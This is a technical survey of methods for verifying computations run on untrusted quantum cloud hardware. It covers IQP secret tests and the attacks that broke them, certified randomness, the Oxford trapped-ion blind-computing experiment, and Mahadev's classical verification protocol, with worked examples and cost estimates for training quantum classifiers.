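A user who can't be sure of any one machine can depend less on it by dividing a job's shots among several, as Upadhyay and Ghosh (2024) propose in *Trustworthy and reliable computing using untrusted and unreliable quantum hardware*. In an adaptive version, the user runs a few shots on each machine, then gives more of the remaining shots to the machines that do better. Upadhyay and Ghosh simulated the tampering, so the size of the benefit depends on how closely real tampering would resemble their model.

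Suppose the correct expectation value is +0.80 and a bad machine returns +0.20. The error is 0.60 if the bad machine runs all the shots, and 0.30 if a good machine runs half of them, because the average is then +0.50. Splitting the shots also lets the user detect the problem by comparing the two machines' results. With 500 shots on each machine, chance would explain a difference of around 0.05, but the results differ by 0.60.

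The user still doesn't know which of the two machines is wrong. A third machine allows a majority vote. During training, the user can also use the labelled examples to see which machine's outputs lead to smaller errors, but the finished model classifies new pictures, which have no labels. Splitting the job also sends the circuit to more organisations, each of which can copy it.

Agreement between machines is harder to interpret than disagreement. In superconducting processors, a qubit in state 1 tends to lose energy and fall to 0, which pushes expectation values towards +1. If the correct value is −0.80, two machines with this fault might both return −0.65. More shots or more machines of the same kind would only make the user more confident in the wrong value. It is plausible that two machines would have such similar errors. Smith and colleagues found that readout errors and the times for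 which qubits hold their state overlapped heavily between IBM's processors, which is why neither made a good fingerprint.

Machines that use different technologies are less likely to share a fault, but their results will also differ more even when the operators are honest, so the user has to accept larger differences. The operators also need to be independent, because a reseller that handles both halves of the job can run them on the same cheap processor under two names.

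### A secret hidden in the circuit

In 2008 Dan Shepherd and Michael Bremner proposed a way for a user with an ordinary laptop to test over the internet whether a provider used a quantum computer at all. The user hides a secret string of bits in a circuit. A quantum computer that runs the circuit returns strings with a statistical bias that only someone who knows the secret can detect.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Cryptographic Verification for Near-Term Quantum Cloud Computing*, tried a five-qubit version in which the secret was 11110. Their circuit has ten gates, each of which rotates a group of qubits together by the same angle. Seven gates produce the bias because their groups contain an odd number of the qubits marked 1 in the secret. The gate on qubits 2, 3 and 4, for instance, has three. The other three gates have two marked qubits each, so they are decoys that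 don't affect the bias. The user can add as many decoys as they like before shuffling the list of gates.

The user scores a returned string by counting the 1s in the marked positions and checking whether the total is even. A perfect quantum computer gives an even total 85.4% of the time, which is ½(1 + 1/√2), while coin tosses give 50%. The best classical method known in 2008 reached 75% without finding the secret.

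Chen and colleagues measured 48.8% on a 5-qubit IBM processor and 49.2% on a 16-qubit one, no better than coin tosses. Both machines were quantum, but they could directly link only certain pairs of qubits, so the circuit needed many extra gates, and the noise from these made the signal undetectable. A laboratory processor based on nuclear magnetic resonance scored 75.5%, and 86.6% after the team corrected for noise. A failed test may therefore mean only that the machine is noisy. Noise is a bigger problem for longer secrets. In the team's simple noise model, each marked qubit multiplies the correlation behind the bias by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the error rate. With 100 marked qubits, ε would have to stay below about 0.17% to beat the classical 75%.

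A five-qubit test also can't show that a job ran on quantum hardware, since a laptop can simulate it. A meaningful test needs a circuit too large to simulate and a secret that stays hidden. In *Forging quantum data* (2019), Gregory Kahanamoku-Meyer showed that the secret could be recovered. His attack starts from the old classical method, in which the forger picks two random bit strings, d and e. The forger writes each gate as a row of 0s and 1s that marks its qubits, then selects the gates whose rows overlap each of d and e in an odd number of places. The forger adds these rows column by column, recording only whether each total is odd or even. The result has an even score three times out of four.

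Kahanamoku-Meyer kept d fixed and varied e. For half of all choices of d, every resulting string has an even score. Each string then gives a linear equation that the secret must satisfy, and with enough equations, a forger can solve for the secret using ordinary algebra. The forger can then return random strings, chosen so that 85.4% have an even score, without running a circuit.

The attack exploits the error-correcting code that Shepherd and Bremner used to build their circuits. Yung and Cheng responded in *Anti-Forging Quantum Data* (2020) with a more general construction that doesn't need that code. It allows any rotation angles and can hide several secrets in one circuit, so a forger has to produce one set of strings that satisfies all of them. The user can estimate the right answer for each secret by random sampling on a classical computer.

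But if the user draws the gates at random, the bias almost always disappears. For one family of random circuits with 50 qubits, Yung and Cheng bound the chance of a correlation of 0.1 or more at less than one in a trillion. They suggest instead designing a small circuit with a strong bias, enlarging it and scrambling the result. They acknowledge that they have no proof that this hides the secret.

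Bremner, Cheng and Zhengfeng Ji published a broader scheme in 2023, with a 300-bit secret as a public challenge. David Gross and Dominik Hangleiter recovered the secret in several ways that same year, in *Secret extraction attacks against obfuscated IQP circuits*. IQP is the family of circuits that all these tests use. Ordinary computers have now broken two constructions, and a user shouldn't rely on a third until others have spent years trying to break it. Protocols with stronger cryptographic foundations exist, but Yung and Cheng estimated in 2020 that they would need thousands of qubits.

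### Random numbers against the clock

Another approach gives the provider too little time to fake the output on a classical computer. In *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025) tested it over the internet on Quantinuum's H2-1, a 56-qubit trapped-ion machine. The client sends a random circuit and the server has to return one output string within seconds. The circuit makes some strings more likely than others, but finding the likely ones on a classical computer takes far longer than the server has.

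The client checks a sample of the answers afterwards with a score called cross-entropy:

score = 2ⁿ × (average probability of the returned strings) − 1.

For large random circuits, a perfect quantum computer scores about 1 and coin tosses score 0. H2-1 returned 30,010 strings, taking just over two seconds for each. Liu and colleagues checked 1,522 of them and found an average score of 0.32. A quantum computer chooses among the likely strings at random, so high-scoring strings that arrive this fast must contain fresh randomness. The team certified 71,313 bits of it, about 4% of the raw bits the machine sent. The guarantee covers a restricted class of attackers with limited computing power, and an attacker with a much faster classical method could defeat it.

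Checking the results took far more computing than sending the circuits, and required several supercomputers with a combined speed of 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. The client has to choose circuits that are too hard to simulate in two seconds but still possible to simulate eventually, so each improvement in classical computing narrows the gap between the two. Few customers of a quantum cloud could pay for such a check. It may be worth the money for a lottery or a cryptographic service that needs public proof that its random numbers are fair, but it would make no sense for someone training a small classifier.

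A later experiment, *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states* (2025), cut the time available for cheating to about 30 milliseconds. The client sent the gates for 64-qubit circuits to Quantinuum's 98-qubit Helios machine in real time but withheld the measurement instructions until the last moment. Unlike the fingerprints, this deadline also limits how far away a hidden helper could be, because a signal can travel at most about 4,500 km and back in 30 milliseconds.

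Both experiments provide evidence only about the strings that came back on time. The provider knows which jobs are challenges, so it could answer them on its best machine and run the customer's classifier on its worst.

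## The Oxford trapped-ion experiment with hidden test rounds

The provider can recognise quarter-turn test circuits, fingerprint experiments and timed challenges, which weakens them as checks. Blind quantum computing removes this weakness by hiding the computation from the provider, who then can't tell a test from a real job. Drmota, Nadlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable blind quantum computing with trapped ions and single photons*, tried the method on a two-ion quantum computer at the University of Oxford. The user, whom these papers call the client, needs an ordinary computer and one quantum device, which measures single photons arriving through an optical fibre.

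### Computing by measurement

An ordinary quantum circuit applies a series of gates and measures the qubits at the end. Measurement-based quantum computing carries out most of the computation through measurements. The machine first entangles many qubits in a fixed pattern. The resulting state is called a graph state because it can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each qubit and a line for each entangling gate. The machine then measures the qubits one at a time, each at a chosen angle. Different programs can use the same pattern and change only the angles.

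Two qubits are enough to show how a measurement can replace a gate. Both start in an equal combination of 0 and 1. A controlled-Z gate, or CZ, then entangles them by reversing the sign of the amplitude for both qubits being 1. Next, the machine measures the first qubit at an angle φ, which distinguishes between two opposite states:

outcome 0: (|0⟩ + e^{iφ}|1⟩)/√2, outcome 1: (|0⟩ − e^{iφ}|1⟩)/√2.

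Each outcome occurs half the time. The measurement uses up the first qubit and changes the second, whose expectation value becomes cos φ after outcome 0 and −cos φ after outcome 1. The client flips the second result whenever the first outcome was 1, so the average over many runs is cos φ.

A single qubit that starts at 0 and rotates by φ about the X axis has the same expectation value, so the measurement acts as an adjustable rotation gate. A longer row of qubits performs several rotations in sequence, and a two-dimensional grid adds gates between qubits. In both, the client often corrects for an outcome of 1 by changing the angles of later measurements. The client and server therefore have to exchange messages during the run, whereas a client who submits a finished circuit only has to wait for the counts.

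### Hiding the angles

Anne Broadbent, Joseph Fitzsimons and Elham Kashefi published the blind version of this method in 2009. For each qubit, the two sides go through five steps:

1. The client picks a secret angle θ at random from the eight multiples of 45° and gives the provider a qubit in the state (|0⟩ + e^{iθ}|1⟩)/√2.
2. The provider applies the CZ gates. They leave the secret angles intact.
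3. The client picks a random bit r and tells the provider to measure at the masked angle δ = φ + θ + r × 180°.
4. The provider measures the qubit and reports the outcome.
5. The client flips the reported outcome if r is 1. This gives the true outcome, because θ has cancelled out and r has only swapped the two possible results.

If the real angle φ is 45° and the client draws θ = 135° and r = 1, it tells the provider to measure at 360°, which is equivalent to 0°. In the next round the client might draw θ = 270° and r = 0, which makes the instruction 315°. All eight instructions are equally likely whatever φ is, so the provider can't learn anything about φ from the instruction alone.

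The provider also holds the qubit and could measure it to try to find θ. The random bit r protects against this. For any φ the provider guesses, the instruction leaves two possible values of θ, 180° apart and equally likely. An equal mix of two opposite states gives random results in any measurement, so the provider can't use the qubit to test the guess. The reported outcomes look random too. In the two-qubit example, the sign of the second result depends on the true first outcome, which the provider can't work out without r.

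The provider still learns the number of qubits, the pattern that links them and the order of the measurements. The client can disguise a small program by running it on a larger standard pattern, so the provider learns only an upper bound on its size. In an image classifier, the image features and the trained angles would both enter as measurement angles, and the mask would hide both. Trained angles are rarely exact multiples of 45°, so the client can approximate them with several measurements or draw all the angles from a finer grid.

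### Hiding the tests

Even with blindness, the provider could measure at the wrong angles or invent the outcomes, and the client would decode nonsense. But blindness lets the client check for this by mixing in test rounds, whose correct outcomes they know in advance, without the provider noticing.

In a test round, the client prepares some of the qubits as plain 0s or 1s, chosen at random. A CZ gate doesn't entangle one of these dummy qubits with its neighbour. It leaves the neighbour unchanged if the dummy is 0 and turns it by 180° if the dummy is 1. The client therefore knows the exact state of any qubit surrounded by dummies, and that qubit serves as a trap. The client tells the provider to measure the trap at the trap's own secret angle, again with a random half turn. For example, if the second qubit in the two-qubit pattern is a dummy set to 1 and the first is a trap with θ = 90° and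 r = 0, the client tells the provider to measure the trap at 90°. The only correct report is 1, because the dummy has turned the trap by 180°.

Test and computation rounds look the same to the provider. Both consist of qubits in unknown states and instructions that are random multiples of 45°, so the provider has to decide whether to cheat without knowing which type of round it is in.

The client colours the graph so that no two linked qubits share a colour. In each test round, the qubits of one randomly chosen colour serve as traps and the rest as dummies, so every qubit is sometimes a trap. A row of qubits or a square grid needs only two colours, so tampering with a qubit in a test round has at least a one-in-two chance of hitting a trap. If half of all rounds are tests, each falsified round has at least a one-in-four chance of producing a failed test. The provider then has at most a 0.3%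 chance of falsifying 20 rounds without a failed test, and less than a one-in-a-million chance of falsifying 50.

Noise also makes tests fail, so the client has to tolerate some failures. In 2021 Leichtle and colleagues worked out how many the client can allow when the problem has a yes-or-no answer. The client runs the computation many times and takes the majority answer. If the correct circuit always gives the right answer, the provider has to falsify at least half of the computation rounds to change the result. Since it can't tell computation rounds from tests, it also falsifies about half of the tests, and with two colours at least half of those fail. A successful attack therefore makes at least a quarter of the tests fail. If the client sets the failure rate for rejecting the job below 25%, the probability of accepting a wrong answer falls exponentially with the number of rounds.

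### Two ions and a photon detector

The Oxford server holds a strontium ion, used to communicate with the client, and a calcium ion, which stores the state of the computation for about ten seconds. A laser pulse makes the strontium ion emit a photon whose polarisation is entangled with the ion's state. The photon travels along the fibre to the client, who measures its polarisation at a secret angle. This puts the ion into a matching state that only the client knows, as if the client had prepared a qubit and sent it over. The client doesn't have to trust the provider to make the entangled pairs properly, because Drmota and colleagues prove that a provider who sends a badly prepared photon learns nothing extra.

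The server then entangles the two ions, swaps their states and measures the strontium ion at the masked angle. The calcium ion now carries the computation, and the strontium ion is free for the next photon. Two ions can therefore process a row of any length, one qubit at a time. The listed operation times add up to about 1.4 milliseconds per qubit.

Most photons get lost on the way to the client, so the server needs about 126 attempts for each photon the client detects. Each attempt takes a microsecond, and the server just tries again if a photon is lost. Earlier experiments, starting in 2012, also used photons for the computation, so a lost photon could ruin the run, and researchers had to keep only the runs in which enough photons arrived. Discarding the other runs scales badly and creates security risks. In the Oxford design, the computation stays in the ions, and the client needs the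 same equipment for a computation of any length.

In the simplest experiment, the client hid one angle and measured the cosine curve from the two-qubit example, using about 2,000 computation rounds and 2,000 test rounds at each setting. The decoded results followed the expected curve, while the raw outcomes available to the server looked random. In a longer version, the client hid two angles.

No real equipment is perfectly blind, and Drmota and colleagues estimated that a provider who examined the strontium ion could learn at most 0.031 bits at each step, out of the three bits needed to specify one of eight angles. Most of this leak came from the wiring, which delayed the signal from one of the client's two detectors by 6.57 nanoseconds relative to the other. The delay also caused a larger leak, which the 0.031 figure doesn't include. The client has to tell the provider when each photon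 arrived, and from these times the provider could learn roughly 0.35 bits about which detector had fired. Around 1.3 metres of extra cable would correct the mismatch and reduce the total leak to roughly 0.001 bits per step. The estimate leaves out side-channel attacks, which exploit unintended signals from the equipment.

Small leaks matter more in machine learning than in a single calculation, because the client runs the same circuit thousands of times. The mask is new each time but the angle it hides is the same, so the leaks can add up. The upper limit on what the provider could learn about an angle reaches three bits after about 100 rounds at 0.031 bits per round, or after 3,000 rounds at 0.001 bits. Drmota and colleagues don't describe an attack that extracts this much information, but their figures don't rule one out.

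### How long a computation the ions could verify

In the test rounds, the first qubit gave the wrong result 20.1% of the time and the second 9.5%. The team always measured the last qubit in a fixed way, so they didn't run a complete verified computation on two qubits. They calculated from the known errors that such a computation would fail about 18% of its tests, below the 25% limit. Matching the detector delays would lower the failure rate to about 14%.

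They also estimated how many repetitions the client would need. Assuming that noise makes at most 18.5% of the tests fail, 24,000 repetitions would reduce two probabilities to one in 100,000 each: that the client accepts a wrong answer, and that the client rejects an honest provider. Of these repetitions, 14,400 would be tests. The client would accept the result if no more than about 20.5% of them failed, two percentage points above the assumed rate. A standard bound on random fluctuations gives the chance that an honest machine exceeds this threshold as

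exp(−2 × 0.02² × 14,400) ≈ 0.00001,

which matches the team's figure. At 1.4 milliseconds per qubit, the whole job would take a little over a minute, not counting calibration. The two-qubit problem it verifies is one that anybody can solve with a pocket calculator.

Longer computations need a better machine. Drmota and colleagues give the limit for q qubits as approximately

1 − (3/4)^(2/q).

The formula follows from the 25% limit if half of the qubits in a test are traps and the traps fail independently. All q/2 traps must then be correct together in at least 75% of tests. With two qubits there is one trap, which may fail 25% of the time. With 10 qubits, each trap may fail 5.6% of the time, and with 100 qubits, 0.57%.

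The Oxford machine already made too many errors at three qubits, where the formula gives 17%. The main cause was the gate between the two ions, which had a fidelity of about 0.91 (a perfect gate would have 1). Researchers have entangled the same two kinds of ion with a fidelity of 0.998 in other systems, so a much better gate is possible. Computations of 100 qubits would still be difficult without error correction, which the experiment didn't use.

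### Later experiments and a simpler client

Several groups published related experiments in 2025. Polacchi and colleagues ran a verified blind computation with more than one client. Gustiani and colleagues ran the tests inside a single ion-trap processor, which removes the photon link but requires the user to trust the machine's controls. Wei and colleagues performed blind gates on diamond qubits in two linked nodes.

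The need for a photonic link is the biggest practical obstacle for today's cloud customers. IBM and Braket accept jobs as text over the internet, so customers can't exchange photons with their machines. Cryptography can replace the link, but the server then needs much more computing resources.

Bourdoncle, Emeriau and colleagues (2024), in *Towards practical secure delegated quantum computing with semi-classical light*, keep the link and simplify the client's equipment. Their client has a weakened laser and adjustable plates that rotate its polarisation. The client gives each pulse a random polarisation, which serves as the secret angle. On the server, the pulse excites a quantum emitter, such as a tiny semiconductor dot with a single electron spin. The emitter gives off a photon that is entangled with the spin and carries the secret angle. Successive photons from the same emitter are already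 entangled, so the server needs far fewer separate entangling gates.

A laser pulse sometimes contains several photons with the same polarisation, and a dishonest provider could use the extra ones to find the angle. With an average of one photon per pulse, about 26% of pulses contain two or more. Bourdoncle and colleagues therefore build each qubit from several pulses with different random angles and use the sum as the secret. A provider who is missing even one angle knows nothing about the sum. The chance that all ten pulses in a group contain extra photons is less than two in a million.

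A dishonest provider could also report the safe pulses as lost and keep only the ones that leaked. To prevent this, the client stops if too many pulses are reported lost. An honest provider with a poor emitter would therefore also fail, because of genuine losses.

An earlier proposal by Dunjko and colleagues also used laser pulses, but the server had to count the photons in each pulse without destroying them. An experiment that avoided this step still needed around 100 million pulses per qubit at best, according to Bourdoncle and colleagues. They present the new scheme as a design with a mathematical proof and an analysis of losses, but don't report building it. The journal *Quantum* published the final version of their paper in December 2025. All six researchers work at Quandela, a company that sells cloud access to photonic quantum computers and would benefit if clients needed only a laser.

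### Why averages are harder to protect than yes-or-no answers

A majority vote can stay correct despite a good deal of tampering. Suppose a circuit should return +1 in 90% of its runs and −1 in the rest. If the provider flips a random tenth of the results, 82% are still +1, so the majority is unchanged. But a quantum machine learning model normally outputs an expectation value, which is estimated by averaging the results, and the flips lower that average from +0.80 to +0.64. A final prediction might still be correct. Training is more sensitive, because the optimiser calculates each slope from the difference between two such averages.

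In *Verifiable blind observable estimation*, Yang, Kashefi and Ollivier (2025) explain why the existing proofs didn't extend to averages. The client could verify each round separately, but the guarantee for a single round improves only slowly as the number of rounds grows. Alternatively, the quantum computer could calculate the average itself and return one verified answer, but it would have to hold all the rounds at once. Averaging 265 runs of a 20-qubit computation this way would take at least 5,300 qubits.

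Their protocol, Verifiable Blind Observable Estimation, does the averaging on the client's ordinary computer. The client shuffles computation and test rounds, sends them all through the blind procedure and decodes the results. If the share of failed tests is below a tolerated rate ω, the client averages the decoded results of the computation rounds. Otherwise the client discards everything. The quantum computer needs no more qubits than for a single round.

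The proof bounds the total error in the average by adding the random error from using a limited number of rounds to the error from tampering. If the graph has K colours and the tests pass, the provider can have falsified little more than a share Kω of the computation rounds. Falsifying a round can at most turn +1 into −1 or the reverse, so tampering moves the average by no more than twice the share of rounds falsified.

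Yang and colleagues' main theorem requires Kω to be smaller than the allowed error ε, which they call the bias. With two colours and the 18% failure rate expected in Oxford, ε has to be larger than 0.36 on a scale from −1 to +1. The client might then get +0.30 when the true value is slightly negative. The proof needs a stricter condition, 2Kω < ε, because an outcome can swing from +1 to −1. The allowed error then has to exceed 0.72, which makes the answer almost useless. The Oxford machine therefore could not have verified a useful expectation value on two qubits, although it could have verified a yes-or-no answer on them.

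For an error of at most 0.2, the tolerated failure rate must be below 10% according to the theorem and below 5% according to the proof. Even the 14% failure rate that the Oxford team expected with corrected timing exceeds both limits. For an error of 0.02, the limits are 1% and 0.5%.

### The cost of a training step

The parameter-shift rule needs two expectation values for each angle, so a model with 20 angles needs 40 of them for each training example. Yang and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the random error in each one. With N computation rounds, the probability that the average is off by ε or more is at most

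2 exp(−ε²N/2).

At an accuracy of 0.2 and 99% confidence, N is about 265. The 40 estimates take 10,600 computation rounds for one training example and one optimiser step, excluding test rounds. If the client used the Oxford plan's ratio of three test rounds to every two computation rounds, the total would be 26,500 rounds.

A model with 20 adjustable angles needs at least 20 measured qubits in its row, which would take about 28 milliseconds per round at Oxford's speed. Running the 10,600 computation rounds for each picture would take about five minutes, so one pass over 1,400 pictures, the size of the training set in Kundu and Ghosh's circuit-board study, would take nearly five days.

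This calculation underestimates the number of rounds needed in two ways. First, the 99% confidence applies to each estimate separately, so the chance that all 40 are accurate could be as low as 67% if the errors are independent. Getting all 40 right with 99% confidence takes about 450 rounds each, or 18,000 in total. Second, the calculation allots the whole allowed error to random fluctuations and leaves none for tampering. An error of 0.2 is also large for a slope that can never exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.02 takes 100 times as many rounds, which is more than a million per example and step.

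The tests could require even more resources than the computation. Suppose the machine is good enough for the client to tolerate only 1% of tests failing, and the client wants an error below 0.2. After the allowance for tampering, 0.16 remains for fluctuations in the computation and test rounds. If that is split evenly between the two, Yang and colleagues' proof guarantees that around 370,000 test rounds are enough for a single estimate with 99% confidence. The real requirement is probably much smaller because the bound is loose, but a client who wants the guarantee would have to run that many until someone tightens the proof.

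In 2025, Inajetovic and colleagues proposed a way to delegate the training of a variational circuit, using a version of the yes-or-no protocol to check each optimisation step. Yang and colleagues point out that this leaves open whether the guarantee still holds when the client combines many checked steps into one procedure. Yang and colleagues' own proof covers such combinations, but the failure probabilities add up. A run with 1,000 steps on one example each would need 40,000 estimates, so even a one-in-a-million chance of failure per estimate could become a 4% chance over the whole run.

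### Cancelling the noise instead of tolerating it

Both protocols treat noise and cheating alike as failed tests, so an honest provider with a noisy machine fails in the same way as a dishonest one. *Verifiable blind probabilistic error cancellation* (Yang, Kashefi and Ollivier, July 2026) proposes a version that accepts large amounts of noise, as long as the noise matches a description the client has in advance.

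It builds on probabilistic error cancellation, a common way to remove known noise from an average. Suppose noise flips each result with a probability of 18% and the true expectation value is +0.80. The measured average shrinks to 0.64 × 0.80, or about +0.51. A client who knows the flip probability can divide by 0.64 to recover +0.80. Noise in the middle of a circuit has more complicated effects, so the general method inserts random corrections into each run and combines the results with positive and negative weights. The correction also magnifies random errors. In this example, they become 1.56 times as large, so the client needs about 2.4 times as many rounds for the same precision, or 647 instead of 265.

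On an ordinary cloud service, this method relies on the provider's calibration data for the noise figures and on the provider's machine to carry out the corrections. With blind computing, the client can make the corrections instead. The client's random masks turn every deviation, whether noise or an attack, into random flips of measurement outcomes, so the client can apply the corrections on their own computer by flipping some of the reported outcomes before using them.

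Yang and colleagues use the test rounds differently to check the noise figures. In each test, the client picks a random set of qubits as traps and records whether the number of wrong outcomes is even or odd. The client does not pass or fail each test individually, but adds and subtracts the results of many tests (a Walsh–Hadamard transform) to estimate how often each pattern of flips occurred. It then compares these frequencies with the expected noise and rejects the job if the total difference is too large. Unlike local simulation, this check catches a provider that overstates its machine's noise, because the exaggerated figures would not match the test results.

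Yang and colleagues calculate that their 2025 protocol can verify an average on an honest machine only if the probability of any error in a round is below ε/8, which is 2.5% for an accuracy (ε) of 0.2. The new protocol has no such limit. They give the example of a machine that flips the final result 49% of the time, which is almost a coin toss. The client can still recover the right answer in principle, but the random errors become 50 times as large, so the job needs 2,500 times as many rounds. An estimate that took 265 rounds would take more than 660,000.

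The method also needs many test rounds. For a machine with one kind of flip at 18% and an accuracy of 0.2, the proof requires at least 62,500 test rounds per estimate, and about ten times as many for an honest provider to pass with 99% confidence. The required number of rounds grows with the square of the number of possible flip patterns. If each of 20 qubits could flip independently, there would be more than a million patterns, and the theorem doesn't cover growth this fast. Yang and colleagues think that noise models with only a few adjustable parameters might be easier to check, but they haven't proved it.

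The noise description also has to be up to date. At an accuracy of 0.2, the proof's guarantee that an honest provider will pass holds only if the actual frequencies of the flip patterns differ from the expected ones by less than 0.05 in total. A machine that drifts further than this between calibration and the job can fail the check even if the provider is honest.

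## Mahadev's protocol for checking a quantum computer with a classical one

Customers of IBM and Braket can't exchange photons with the machines they rent, so they can't use the Oxford method. In 2004 Daniel Gottesman asked whether a user with only an ordinary computer could check a quantum computation. For years, the known methods required either a small quantum device for the user or two entangled quantum computers that couldn't communicate with each other. In *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations*, Mahadev (2018) found a way for a user with only an ordinary computer to check a single untrusted quantum computer by exchanging ordinary messages with it. The server measures its own qubits, but the user disguises the instructions so that the server can't tell which of two measurements it is carrying out.

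### Equations with small errors

The disguise comes from a problem called learning with errors. Someone picks a few secret numbers and publishes equations about them, each slightly wrong. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Suppose the secret is (3, 5) and the numbers wrap around at 17. Two correct equations are:

2 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 41, which wraps around to 7

11 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 53, which wraps around to 2.

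The publisher adds 1 to the first total and subtracts 1 from the second, so the published totals are 8 and 1. Solving these equations with ordinary algebra gives (9, 1), which is far from the secret.

Further equations help to rule out wrong answers, but each one has its own unknown error. With two secret numbers there are only 289 possibilities, so a laptop can try them all. With 500 secret numbers there are about 10⁶¹⁵. Faster methods exist, but their running time still grows almost exponentially with the number of secrets, even on a quantum computer.

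The same equations can produce a function in which two inputs share one output. Zhu, Kahanamoku-Meyer and colleagues (2021) describe a simple version in *Interactive Proofs of Quantumness via Mid-Circuit Measurements*. The input is one bit followed by a list of numbers. The function puts the numbers into the left-hand sides of the equations and, if the bit is 1, adds the published totals. It then rounds the results, for instance by recording only whether each is in the lower or upper half of the range.

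In the example, the bit 0 with the numbers (7, 15) gives 0 and 1 before rounding, and the bit 1 with (4, 10) gives 1 and 0. The two results differ only by the errors in the equations, and rounding removes the difference. Such a pair of inputs is called a claw. Subtracting (4, 10) from (7, 15) gives the secret, (3, 5), so anyone who finds a claw learns the secret.

A real function uses many more equations, so that almost no other inputs share the output. The user creates the equations together with a trapdoor, extra information that makes it easy to recover both inputs from an output. Mahadev's protocol also needs a second type of function, in which every output has only one input. Without the trapdoor, the server can't tell the two types apart.

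### The four messages

For each qubit, the user wants one of two measurements. A standard measurement reads the qubit as 0 or 1, and a Hadamard measurement applies a Hadamard gate first. The two sides exchange four messages:

1. The user sends a function for each qubit. A function with two inputs per output requests a Hadamard measurement, and a function with one input per output requests a standard one.
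2. The server applies each function to a combination of all possible inputs, with the qubit as the first bit. It measures the output and sends it to the user. This output is the server's commitment.
3. The user chooses at random between a test round and a measurement round, and tells the server which it is.
4. The server measures its remaining qubits accordingly and sends the results.

Suppose the qubit starts as a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ and the function has two inputs per output. After the second message, the server holds

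a|0⟩|x₀⟩ + b|1⟩|x₁⟩,

where x₀ and x₁ are the two lists of numbers that lead to the committed output, written as bits. The qubit keeps both of its possible values because the output is compatible with either. The user can calculate x₀ and x₁ with the trapdoor. The server can measure its qubits to get one of them, but then it loses the other.

In a test round, the server makes standard measurements and returns either 0 with x₀ or 1 with x₁. The user checks that this input gives the committed output. In a measurement round, the server makes Hadamard measurements and returns a bit m′ for the original qubit and a string d for the rest. The user then decodes the true result m:

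m = m′ ⊕ d·(x₀ ⊕ x₁).

The symbol ⊕ gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The dot gives 1 if both strings have a 1 in an odd number of positions, and 0 otherwise. For example, if x₀ is 101 and x₁ is 011, they differ in the first two positions, so x₀ ⊕ x₁ is 110. If the server reports d = 010, d and 110 both have a 1 only in the second position, so the dot gives 1 and the user flips m′.

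If the user sent a function with one input per output, the commitment contains the result of the standard measurement. The user recovers that result with the trapdoor and ignores the server's answer in a measurement round.

A dishonest server could report any m′, but it doesn't know whether the user will flip it. To control the decoded result, the server needs information about both x₀ and x₁, and to pass the tests, it needs a valid input. Mahadev proves that a server able to do both could solve the learning-with-errors problem. The server can still reverse the sign of an amplitude between the commitment and the measurement, but this doesn't help it, because it could have committed to the altered state instead.

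If the server always passes the tests, then no efficient computer can therefore distinguish the decoded results from measurements of a genuine quantum state. If it fails a fraction p of the tests, the probabilities of the results may be off by about √p. A 1% failure rate allows a deviation of about 0.1, and reducing it to 0.01 requires a failure rate of 0.01%.

The proof assumes that the server can't solve learning with errors. This assumption is common in cryptography, but nobody has proved it. A later breakthrough wouldn't undermine results that a user has already checked, because the server would have needed the solution when it answered in order to cheat. In the Oxford experiment, by contrast, the secret angles stay hidden even from a provider with unlimited computing power.

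### Turning a computation into a state that can be checked

So far, the user knows only that the server measured some quantum state. To check a computation, the user asks for a history state, which combines all its steps and uses extra qubits as a clock to label them. The user checks how badly the state violates a list of rules: the computation must start correctly, each step must follow from the previous one, and the last step must contain the claimed answer. Physicists call the average penalty for violations the energy.

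Stricker, Carrasco and colleagues (2022), in *Towards experimental classical verification of quantum computation*, work through an example with one qubit and one gate. The qubit starts at 0, and after the gate it reads 0 with probability cos²α, where α is an adjustable angle. The user knows in advance that this probability is either above 60% ("yes") or below 10% ("no"), and the server claims that it is above 60%. The history state has one data qubit and one clock qubit:

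(|0⟩|0⟩ + U|0⟩|1⟩)/√2,

where U is the gate. The rules give a penalty of 6 if the data qubit reads 1 at time 0, and a penalty of 2 if it reads 1 at time 1. A third rule penalises any state whose two halves are not related by the gate. An honest server breaks only the second rule. The clock reads 1 half the time, and the data qubit then reads 1 with probability sin²α, so the energy is ½ × sin²α × 2 = sin²α.

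If the answer is "yes", this energy is below 0.4. If the answer is "no", every state has an energy above 0.5, so the server can't prepare a state that supports a false "yes". The user can estimate the energy using only standard and Hadamard measurements, the two kinds the protocol provides.

In this compact form, a computation with T gates needs log₂(T + 1) clock qubits, rounded up. A circuit with 20 qubits and 100 gates therefore has a history state of 27 qubits. The protocol disguises only the measurements, so the provider can still read the circuit and copy the data and trained angles in it.

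The protocol is for yes-or-no questions, but a variational circuit usually returns an expectation value. The user could ask whether the value is above 0, then whether it is above 0.5 or −0.5, depending on the first answer, and keep halving the range. Getting within 0.01 takes at least seven questions. A 20-angle model needs 40 expectation values for one training step on one picture, so that step would take at least 280 verified questions.

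### What the server needs

Stricker and colleagues ran the one-gate example on a processor with eight ions at the University of Innsbruck. Two ions held the history state and six computed the functions. The functions had only four possible inputs, so anyone could invert them by hand. The experiment therefore demonstrated the steps of the protocol but gave no protection against a dishonest server.

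It also showed how much noise the protocol adds. The history state had a fidelity of about 0.945 when measured directly and 0.852 when measured through the protocol, so the error was 2.7 times as large. A perfect machine could have proved a "yes" for any angle up to about 39°, but the real one could do so only up to about 11°, where measuring the qubit gives 0 about 96% of the time.

The server also has to measure some of its qubits and keep the others intact until the user chooses a test or a measurement. Zhu and colleagues did this on a trapped-ion machine, using up to 11 qubits and 145 gates, in a simpler protocol that only tests whether the server is quantum. They moved the two groups of ions about half a millimetre apart so that the light used to measure one group wouldn't disturb the other.

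The user in the experiment was a program in the machine's control system, with its choices loaded in advance. A classical computer could score at most 2 on the test, and a perfect quantum computer could score up to 3. In one version of the test, the machine scored 2.55 when it made all its measurements at the end and 2.18 when it measured some qubits partway through. A user connecting over the internet would add a further delay of perhaps a tenth of a second. Trapped ions can hold their states for that long, but superconducting qubits can't without error correction.

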